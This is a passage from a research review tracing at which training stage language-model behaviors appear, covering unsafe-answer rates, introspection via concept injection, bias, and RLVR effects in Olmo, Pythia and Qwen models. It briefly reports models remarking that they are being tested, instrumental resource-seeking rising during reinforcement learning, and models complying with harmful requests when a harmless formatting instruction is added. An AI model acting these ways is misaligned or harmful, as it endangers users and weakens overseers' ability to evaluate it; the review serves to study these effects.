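Reasoning during the test may also contribute to the Think model's higher unsafe rate. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written-out reasoning, so Latif and colleagues compared the two modes using the same weights. The unsafe rate was 1.7 to 9.1 points higher with reasoning on, depending on the model's size. The final Think model's rate was higher than the final Instruct model's by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points on AILuminate, both within that range.

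*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) starts each Think checkpoint's response with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answers directly. The same control could help explain the gap in unsafe rates between Think and Instruct. If the Think rate fell to the Instruct level, the reasoning would be the likely source of the gap. Otherwise, the gap would more likely come from what the two branches had learned.

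### The starting point of the Instruct branch

Latif and colleagues describe the Think and Instruct branches as starting from the same base model. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Olmo 3 assistant first trains on the Think SFT data, and that the Instruct models then go through a second round of SFT.

In that case, the SORRY-Bench rate in the Instruct lineage fell from 39.0 percent in the base model to 8.9 percent after Think SFT, and then to 3.0 percent after Instruct SFT. The Instruct data would account for about 6 points of the 36-point drop, but a researcher who compared only the base model with the Instruct SFT model would have attributed all 36 points to that data.

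The RL-Zero models, by contrast, start from the base model, which had an unsafe rate of 39.0 percent on SORRY-Bench. Their own rates ranged from 10.3 percent for the model trained on instruction following to 55.7 percent for the one trained on a general mixture, so the same kind of training lowered the rate in one case and raised it in the other. Knowing only the name of a stage is therefore not enough to predict whether a behavior will increase or decrease.

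### How well explanations predict behavior

Mayne and colleagues used Olmo 3's checkpoints to study whether a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model gets this prediction and a description of a new patient who differs from the first in at most two features. It then guesses the first model's prediction for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

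If the explanation is accurate, it should improve the guess. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the normalized gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33 percent. A negative value means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

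The gain stayed flat or fell between the last pretraining checkpoint and the finished base model. It then rose through post-training in both branches and at both sizes, reaching 34.3 percent in Olmo 3.1 32B Think. The one exception was Instruct SFT, which started from the Think SFT checkpoint and lowered the gain. Someone who assumed that this stage started from the base model would have used the wrong checkpoint for comparison and could have missed the drop.

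Post-training could raise the gain just by making a model's answers more consistent, without making the model better at describing its own reasoning. Even a perfect explanation can't make a model fully predictable if it often changes its answer to the same question. For Qwen3 32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who knew the model's most common answer to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8 percent. To check whether consistency explains a higher gain, a researcher could calculate this upper limit for each Olmo checkpoint.

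Better writing is another possible cause. Mayne and colleagues separately tested replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model family that had given the same answer. For the three largest Qwen3 models, the gain fell only from 34.2 to 31.2 percent, so an outside model could supply most of the useful information from the question and answer alone. The remaining 3 points are the best evidence of self-knowledge. Repeating this swap at every Olmo stage would show whether post-training increases those points or only the part that any capable model could supply.

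### What a comparison of the first and last models misses

In most of these studies, the behavior moves in one direction and then back. A researcher who tested only Olmo's base and final models for hint-following would find a low rate in both and miss the peak at SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the Think branch's unsafe rate rose from 8.9 percent after SFT to 12.2 percent, then fell to 7.6 percent by the end. Someone who tested it only after SFT and at the end could conclude that the later stages had made little difference.

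Researchers can easily overlook a reversal even when they have all the checkpoints. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3 distinguishes sources that describe their methods coherently from sources that don't. The text reports a steady improvement from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 in Olmo 3.1, but the table gives 0.39 after DPO, which is below the starting value. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), instrumental behavior, meaning the pursuit of things like resources that help with almost any goal, also rose and then fell during reinforcement learning.

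Trends in a behavior often change direction at DPO, but DPO doesn't affect every behavior the same way. In Olmo 3, it made unsafe answers more common and remarks about testing less common, at least on harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports similarly mixed effects in Tülu 3, an earlier family of models with public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The paper tracks habits that the models picked up from quirks in their SFT data. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others but generally didn't remove them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen.

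Some behaviors change little after the first post-training stage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the OLMo 2 7B base model failed to recall information from its prompt in 194 of 400 trials. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 in the final model. For this ability, comparing the base and final models would have given nearly the same result as comparing the base and SFT models.

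A reversal can also appear by chance. If a behavior's true rate were the same at all four checkpoints, measurement noise would put the four results in a random order. Only two of the 24 possible orders rise or fall steadily, so the measured rates would change direction at least once in 11 cases out of 12. The researcher therefore has to test each change separately, by comparing neighboring checkpoints on the same prompts and calculating an interval for the difference. In the Instruct branch on AILuminate, the increase at DPO is large enough to pass such a test. The increase after RLVR, from 8.9 to 9.8 percent, is about 11 responses out of 1,200 and could easily be noise.

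A single onset also leaves out too much when a behavior rises and falls. With a 10 percent threshold on SORRY-Bench, the Think lineage starts above the threshold, drops below it at SFT, rises above it again at DPO and ends below it. A developer who wanted to release the DPO checkpoint would need to know about the rise at DPO, even though unsafe answers first appeared much earlier.

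## Testing whether the located stage is the cause

If a behavior is missing before DPO and present after it, something in that stage probably produced it, but the two checkpoints don't show what. A stage changes several things at once, which is why the drop at DPO in remarks about testing still has competing explanations.

Several things typically change at once between training stages, as they did in the Instruct branch of Olmo 3. Between SFT and DPO, Ettinger and colleagues switched from training the model to imitate one response to training it on comparisons between two. They also left out the 227,579 tool-use prompts from SFT, added 10,000 prompts for synthetic conversations with several turns, had a GPT model judge some of the pairs, and adjusted the data to discourage long answers. A behavior that appears after DPO could come from the objective, the prompts, the responses, their format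 or their length.

To test whether a particular part of a training stage causes the behavior, a researcher can retrain from the checkpoint before the stage with only that part changed. A rerun with nothing changed serves as the control, since the researcher's setup may not match the developer's exactly. If the behavior appears in the control but not in the changed run, the original part was necessary under those conditions. If the behavior appears in both, the original part wasn't necessary.

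### Injecting a concept

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of such experiments on Olmo 3.1 32B to find out when a model starts to report that someone has altered its activations.

Their test, concept injection, comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). To inject the concept "bread", they first gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer. Subtracting the average activations for 100 unrelated words left a vector v that roughly represents bread. They then added this vector while the model answered a different prompt:

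new activation = old activation + α × v,

where α sets the strength of the injection.

The prompt explains that a researcher will inject a thought in half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A judge model decides whether the answer claims a detection. The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model claims a detection, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials, which have no injection, in which it does. The relevant measure is the difference between the two rates.

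Lindsey found that Anthropic's production models almost never gave false positives, while base models often did. No base model identified injected concepts more often than it gave false positives. This suggested that models gain the ability to identify injected concepts during post-training, but it didn't show at which stage.

Macar and colleagues tested the Olmo checkpoints on 50 concepts. The base model had a high false positive rate and couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Neither could the SFT model, whose detection rate was 11.5 points below its false positive rate. This may be because a strong injection can garble an answer, and the judge counts incoherent answers as non-detections. DPO was the first stage with a false positive rate near zero. Its detection rate was 9.8 points higher, so the model detected roughly one injection in ten.

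### Retraining from the SFT checkpoint

To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, mostly on top of the SFT checkpoint. Each run made one pass through 5,000 randomly chosen preference pairs from the Instruct data. The table gives the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Training | Difference |
|---|---|
| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
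| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
| DPO with reversed pairs | −21.8 |

The standard DPO run, which is the control, reproduced the change with a small sample of the data, but SFT on the preferred responses from the same pairs did not. Learning to imitate the content, format and length of those responses therefore isn't enough to produce the behavior.

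DPO uses a reference model, a copy of the model from before DPO, to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Removing the reference model made little difference, and adding a drift penalty to SFT didn't help, which rules out staying close to the starting point as the explanation. The exact DPO formula isn't essential either, since another loss that contrasts preferred and rejected responses worked just as well.

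In the shuffled run, the preferred response in each pair was chosen by coin flip. The model trained on the same text with the same loss, but the pairs no longer consistently favored one kind of response, and the trained model could not tell the trials apart. Exposure to both responses under a contrastive loss is therefore not enough to produce that ability. However, the shuffled run still finished 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, so part of the change may not depend on the preferences.

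Reversing every pair made the model worse than it was before. Macar and colleagues call the contrast between responses the main driver, but the reversed run has the same contrast. The direction of the contrast must therefore matter too, and they don't identify what about the preferred responses makes the difference.

Running DPO on the base model shows that SFT isn't necessary, although the smaller gain suggests that it may help.

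They also checked whether one kind of data was responsible. The difference was still +11.5 without the safety pairs, which might teach a model to deny having thoughts. It stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 whichever of the eight subject areas they left out, so no single area is necessary. Training on any one area alone produced at least a small effect, ranging from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual data.

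The result depends on β, the constant in the DPO loss that controls how far training can move the model. The standard run used a β of 0.1. With β at 0.5, the difference was −0.3, and a researcher who had tried only 0.5 would have concluded that DPO doesn't produce the behavior.

The effect was much weaker in a second model family. DPO on Olmo's data raised the difference in the base version of Gemma 3 27B from −2.7 to +4.6 at best, while Google's finished assistant reached +38.2. DPO therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the rise, and Google hasn't published the post-training data that might explain the rest.

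### Noticing an injection and saying yes

The retraining experiments show that DPO can make Olmo's yes-or-no answers informative, but they don't rule out that the model already had usable information about the injection before DPO. Two other studies of the Olmo 3 family asked models where the change was, instead of asking a yes-or-no question.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them, by setting some to zero or adding random noise. They asked the models which sentence's activations had been disturbed. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B already did better than chance, and the SFT, DPO and final versions each answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

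Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed this ability through the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B. They injected a vector, four times as large as a typical activation, into one of nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

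| Checkpoint | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could read the information long before the model could report it. Even before training, when the network's parameters were random, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time. An injection leaves traces that spread through the network whether or not it has learned anything, so a successful probe is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

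Rubin and colleagues got the figure of 89.6 percent by choosing the injection layer and strength that gave the base model its best score, and injecting six layers later reduced it to 37.7 percent. The released base model had also been through midtraining and long-context extension, so some of the improvement may have come from those stages. Rubin and colleagues point out that their task differs from the yes-or-no question, so their results don't contradict the finding about DPO. The ability to report where a change was made appears before post-training, even though reliable reports that there was a change begin only at DPO.

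It is still unclear what DPO changed. Fornasiere and colleagues also asked models whether a single sentence had been disturbed. They found that DPO made Olmo more reluctant to answer yes when uncertain, but no less sensitive to the disturbance. A similar shift could explain much of the concept injection result, as an invented example shows.

Suppose each trial gives the model an internal score for how unusual its activations are, and the model answers yes if the score is above a cutoff. The scores are normally distributed with an average of zero with or without an injection, but an injection raises their standard deviation from 1 to 2.

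| Cutoff | Yes, with no injection | Yes, with an injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 60% | −9 |
| 2.5 | 1% | 11% | +10 |

The two rows differ only in the cutoff, yet the first resembles Olmo after SFT and the second Olmo after DPO. The difference between the official checkpoints could therefore reflect a stricter cutoff for answering yes, with no improvement in detecting injections.

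Macar and colleagues have some evidence of a deeper change. In Gemma 3 27B, they found internal features that promote a default answer of no, and injecting a concept made these features less active. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds part of the mechanism. But a higher cutoff might also appear inside a model as a new default of no. If researchers recorded the probability of "yes" on every trial, they could compare the Olmo checkpoints at the same false positive rate, which would help separate the two explanations.

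### Changing the pronouns near the end of pretraining

Retraining with one change also works within pretraining, if the developer has kept the data order and the optimizer's state. Biderman and colleagues used this method to test whether the pronouns in Pythia's training text affect the models' gender bias.

They returned the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models trained on the deduplicated Pile to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens, or 7 percent, before the end of training. They then repeated the rest of the run with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also tried starting 63 billion tokens, or 21 percent, before the end. The original models served as controls.

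Training on two different datasets would have been a much weaker test, because the datasets would differ in far more than their pronouns. Even data order might affect bias, and here it was the same.

Biderman and colleagues measured the effect on two benchmarks. On WinoBias, which has sentences about people in various occupations, they counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the pronoun that fits the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs has pairs of sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are, and the score is how often the model gives a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

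The change reduced stereotyped answers on WinoBias at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favoring the stereotype to favoring its opposite. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

The experiment shows that changing the pronouns in the last 7 percent of the training text is enough to shift these scores, even though the learning rate is then only about a tenth of its peak. It doesn't show that the bias began there, because the original models had trained on 279 billion tokens before the retraining point, and much of their bias could have formed by then. To find where it began, a researcher would still need to run the benchmarks on the earlier checkpoints.

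It is also unclear what changed in the models. If a model came to prefer "she" for everyone, it would give fewer stereotyped answers about mechanics and more about nurses. Its score on a balanced test would move toward 50 percent even if the link between jobs and gender had not weakened. A general shift toward "she" can't fully explain the 6.9B model's reversal, but reporting results separately for male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs would show how much it contributes. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fluctuated a good deal during training, and Biderman and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the benchmark caused this.

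### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

The pronoun experiment began with a guess about which data mattered. A researcher without such a guess can rank the training examples by how likely each is to have caused a behavior, then retrain the model without the highest-ranked ones.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies this to OLMo 2 7B, which sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The SFT model almost never did this, but after DPO the rate was 7.63 percent over 120 prompts with 100 responses each. The evidence that the rate grew gradually during DPO comes from only ten prompts.

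For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one. The difference is the direction in which the pair should push the model. They calculated a similar direction for the behavior from harmful answers and refusals, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabeled. In these pairs, the user had made a harmful request, the preferred response complied, and the rejected one refused.

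The researchers then changed 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the data, and repeated the whole DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint. As a control, they made the same changes to randomly chosen pairs. The table shows how often the retrained models complied. The model trained on the original data complied 7.63 percent of the time.

| Change | Highest-ranked pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.86% | 6.67% |
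| Preferred and rejected responses swapped | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced the behavior much more than removing random ones, so those pairs did contribute to it. Swapping them reduced it further but is a less direct test of the cause, because swapping adds training toward refusal as well as removing training toward compliance. Swapping random pairs also lowered the rate considerably, so some of the reduction didn't depend on finding the right pairs.

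The behavior didn't disappear, either because the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or because something else also contributes. The researchers also grouped prompts and preference pairs by how closely their directions matched, to find behaviors they hadn't specified in advance. On Olmo 3 7B, this led them to the roleplay prompts on which DPO increased harmful responses. They didn't retrain that model, so the link between those responses and particular pairs remains a correlation.

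In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that DPO on Olmo 3's data lowered refusals of harmful requests in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The Llama models had different pretraining, so the effect doesn't depend on a peculiarity of Olmo's base model. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, which suggests that the data made the models more willing to comply in general.

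Besides filtering the data, they tried reward shaping, which adds or subtracts a score for a chosen concept during training. Of the methods they tried, it most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. But reward shaping can push a behavior beyond anything the data teaches, so its success doesn't show that the data caused the original problem. Removing the suspected examples is a better way to test whether it did.

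Such tests require the individual preference pairs as well as the checkpoints. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, quotes one of the researchers as saying they didn't have to guess which part of the pipeline was responsible, because they could change a component and compare the result with the official model.

### One run, small adapters and earlier stages

Retraining can settle whether an ingredient matters in one setup, but a single run per condition leaves the ingredient's effect uncertain. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, removing 12,000 random pairs gave a harmful response rate of 8.18 percent, while removing 30,000 gave 6.67 percent. The confidence intervals don't overlap, though the larger removal has no obvious reason to make the model safer. The intervals cover variation between prompts but not variation between training runs, which is probably at least as large here.

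The same applies to Macar and colleagues' experiments. The 28-point gap between DPO and SFT on the preferred responses is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, but the 1.6-point gap between DPO with and without a reference model could easily be. When compute is limited, it makes sense to repeat the control and the most important comparison with several seeds before adding more variants.

Adapters let these experiments run with less compute, but their results can differ from those of the original stage. The standard DPO adapter reached +14.4 with 5,000 pairs, while the official checkpoint, which trained on far more data, reached only +9.8. The adapter result shows that DPO can produce the behavior, but it doesn't establish that the official run produced it in the same way. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short or the adapter too limited.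 The official SFT model also failed the test after a much longer stage, which makes the failure of the SFT adapters more convincing.

Earlier stages can also affect the outcome. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO made a Llama model more likely to write certain kinds of objectionable fan fiction. They removed the matching examples from the DPO data, but the behavior still tended to increase. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behavior during SFT, and that related DPO examples strengthened it. If so, removing the matching DPO examples would not prevent the increase, even though DPO caused it.

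When two stages interact like this, it may be impossible to divide the credit between them. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 percent of responses if neither the SFT data nor the DPO data contains the relevant examples, 2 percent if only one does, and 9 percent if both do. Removing the examples from either dataset lowers the rate by 7 points, so the two effects add up to 14 points, although the total increase was only 8. A researcher who changed only the DPO data would attribute nearly all of the behavior to DPO. To find the interaction, they would have to test all four combinations, which means repeating SFT as well as DPO.

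## Reinforcement learning for reasoning as a separate axis

SFT and DPO train on written responses, so a researcher can find the ones that might be causing a behavior, remove them and retrain. In RLVR, the model learns from its own attempts instead, so a behavior can become more common without appearing in any dataset.

RLVR can also change a model substantially without changing its size or pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 32B Think on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. They report that it scored 34.4 percent after DPO, 47.6 percent after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 68.1 percent after 2,300 steps. With a threshold of 60 percent, the onset is between steps 750 and 2,300, and it can only be found by testing checkpoints from reinforcement learning.

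### What happens in one step

Many RLVR recipes use a method called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. At each step, the model writes several answers to every problem in a batch, and a program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each answer with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

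Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The optimizer makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and some recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The updated model then writes new answers for the next step.

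The reward applies to the whole answer, including habits that have nothing to do with solving the problem. If a model's remark that it is being tested appears more often in its correct attempts than in its wrong ones, training will tend to reinforce the remark too.

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has about an 8 percent chance of at least one success in eight. At 0.01 percent, the chance is less than one in a thousand. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes this barrier and reports that mixing in easier problems can overcome it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that RLVR works only if the base model already gives the desired behavior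 enough probability.

Training time is a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Ettinger and colleagues first needed 14 days on nine machines for one pass through their problems. After they improved the software, a pass took seven days on five machines. Counting training steps is better, but the amount of training in each step still depends on the number of problems, the number of attempts at each and the length of the answers.

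### Whether RLVR creates abilities or surfaces them

If RLVR reinforces only answers that the model already produces, it may not teach the model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

RLVR can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. For example, if a base model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time, and RLVR raises one rate to 50 percent and lowers the other to 0.01 percent, average pass@1 rises from 1 percent to about 25 percent, but average pass@256 falls from about 92 percent to about 51 percent.

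| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| After RLVR | 25% | 51% |

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) traces the dispute to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, who found this kind of reversal in real models. The trained model was ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base model had overtaken it by 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model can already produce.

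Other researchers disagreed. Liu and colleagues argued that longer training expands what a model can solve, and that their model, ProRL, kept outperforming its base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied RLVR to a range of base models, also described the gains as more than a reranking of existing answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that RL-Zero training on math improved Olmo 3's pass@32 on two years of the AIME competition, and took this as evidence that RLVR had extended the model's initial capabilities. But 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the base model eventually overtakes the trained one.

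*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the total. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, though, because a model that solves a problem 0.5 percent of the time has a 28 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Sampling the base model again on the newly solved problems would show how many it could already solve occasionally.

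Yang tested whether the reversals were statistically significant. To pass, a trained model had to be significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after correction for multiple comparisons.

The token limit affected the result. On 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained with RLVR, showed no reversal at a limit of 8,000 tokens, a reversal without statistical support at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 30.6 percent of its answers and DeepScaleR in 12.2 percent. Most unfinished answers count as wrong, so the short limit made the base model look weaker than it was.

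Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems outside DeepScaleR's training data, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The results did not show that the two 7B models fell behind their base models. The two 1.5B models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. One of them was ProRL, which Liu and colleagues had used to argue for longer training.

The losses came from a small minority of problems. For example, the base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models, most hard problems became easier, but the solve rate fell to zero on 2 to 3 percent of those the base model could solve. On these, the trained model almost always finished its answer and kept arriving at the same wrong result. In most cases, giving it the first 4,096 tokens of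 a correct solution didn't help.

In a separate experiment, Yang used GRPO to train four models from one 1.5B base model. All four fell behind the base at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a model trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base throughout. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical account that fits both sides of the dispute, in which the trained model falls behind the base only if its losses extend far enough into the hardest problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved that the trained model no longer solves, although its evidence comes from one model family and two math benchmarks.

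The same uncertainty applies to safety-relevant behaviors. If a behavior appears in none of 200 responses from the starting checkpoint, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, which is enough for RLVR to amplify. A researcher should draw thousands of samples from that checkpoint before claiming that reinforcement learning created the behavior.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that RLVR raised the math scores of Qwen2.5-Math models even when it rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong answers. Random rewards should be useless if RLVR works by rewarding correct answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the gains were less consistent in other model families.

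One explanation is contamination. If a model saw the benchmark's questions and answers during pretraining, almost any further training might make it more likely to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with several false reward signals, including one decided by coin flip and an inverted one given only for wrong answers. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the paper found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized, correct rewards produced lasting gains but random and inverted ones did not.

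*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of Qwen models and argued that false rewards activate layers that retrieve memorized answers. For these tests, it classed a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterward. The model could have improved for other reasons, such as a better answer format, so this evidence partly assumes its conclusion.

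Contamination may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, which limits how far an update pushes a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a typical limit of 20 percent, one update stops pushing a token upward at 1.2 percent if it started at 1 percent, and at 96 percent if it started at 80 percent. Random updates could therefore favor whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias can't explain the gains on its own. It also reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That list may be incomplete, though, and the test problems could be contaminated even if the training problems aren't.

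### A control with known training data

Outside researchers can't search Qwen's training data, so they can't check directly for contamination. Ettinger and colleagues designed RL-Zero partly to avoid this problem, so they removed overlaps with the base model's training text. They also dropped problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts, which left 13,300 math problems.

They then trained the base model with random rewards as a negative control. They expected this training to bring out any benchmark answers the model had memorized. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which they took as evidence that the removal had worked.

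They also compared midtraining data by applying the same math training to two early midtrained models, one of which had seen too little written-out reasoning. That model's answers did not grow longer during reinforcement learning, and it did not learn to backtrack or check its work. A researcher who saw only the reinforcement learning checkpoints might have attributed the difference to that stage.

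### Where "Wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before reconsidering a step. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the model came to use the word several times more often, and reports described an "aha moment" in which it learned to reevaluate its work. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of open models to find where it came from.

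They had each checkpoint solve problems from the benchmark MATH-500 and counted occurrences of the word per 1,000 generated tokens, treating any rate below 0.05 as absence. In Olmo 3 7B, the word first appeared during midtraining, whose data included written-out reasoning.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.04 |
| End of midtraining | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 4.94 |
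| RL-Zero on math, step 1,900 (peak) | 17.0 |
| RL-Zero on math, final | 12.4 |

The threshold decides which stage gets the credit. At 0.05, the onset is in midtraining, while at 10 it would be in reinforcement learning.

Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that lacked the word "Wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed below the threshold in 17 of the models. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, for example, went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent accuracy and wrote "Wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The exception was trained from the Qwen3 4B base model, which had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. The pretraining data for Qwen3 may have included reasoning traces, so the word could have been latent in the base model. By contrast, 13 of 14 models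 fine-tuned on reasoning traces adopted the word.

Once a model uses the word "Wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO for 400 steps from the Olmo 3 base model, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the official RL-Zero run, the rate had risen to 1.58 times that value by the same step. They also fine-tuned a 1.5B Qwen model on 512 solutions containing "Wait", which raised the rate to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in more than 3 million tokens of output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

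The word also disappeared in a repeat with a much higher token limit, which suggests that the original limit wasn't the cause. The limit was a possible cause because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit it and earned no reward, so training favored shorter answers.

How often the word appears also depends on the sampling temperature. The figures in the table are for a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, the final RL-Zero model wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model. A sweep that changed temperature partway through would be almost meaningless for this behavior.

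Kou and colleagues tested what "Wait" signals by inserting an arithmetic error into partly finished solutions and checking whether the model soon wrote the word. The base model did so in 47.1 percent of cases and the final RL-Zero model in 73.7 percent. The rate after error-free steps also rose, from 19.9 to 25.4 percent. The word distinguished errors from correct steps better after training, but because both rates changed, anyone who monitors reasoning by counting hesitation words would have to recalibrate for each checkpoint.

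Counting a word avoids the need for a judge, which can reverse the direction of a trend as well as change its size. Kou and colleagues had human experts label a small sample of 60 sentences from the base and final RL-Zero models by whether each revised an earlier step. After weighting, the human labels put the revision rate at 1.3 percent before training and 15.9 percent after. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 percent, while another's roughly matched the human labels.

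The study shows that a model's increasing use of "Wait" is poor evidence that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work. The study doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning sometimes teaches this, because a model can reconsider a step without writing "Wait".

### Random rewards before and after midtraining

Mao and colleagues instead used random rewards to find out how much a checkpoint can improve without feedback on which answers are right. They trained pretraining and midtraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B for 500 steps each, using reinforcement learning on freshly generated arithmetic word problems. Some runs rewarded correct answers and others rewarded answers at random. The table shows the average change in accuracy on new problems.

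| Starting checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pretraining | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into midtraining | Large gain | +26.8 points |

The early checkpoint could not learn even from correct rewards. By the end of pretraining, the model answered only 2.5 percent of the problems correctly, but 500 steps of training with correct rewards raised this to above 80 percent on average. A researcher who gave both checkpoints this training would find an onset only in the later one, so the step at which a behavior begins is hard to interpret without knowing the starting checkpoint.

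A checkpoint's current accuracy also poorly predicts how much reinforcement learning will improve it. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5 percent before reinforcement learning, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 percent.

The random-reward result after 5 billion tokens of midtraining is less stable. Midtraining seems to make large gains possible but not reliable. The average gain at that checkpoint came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across the 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

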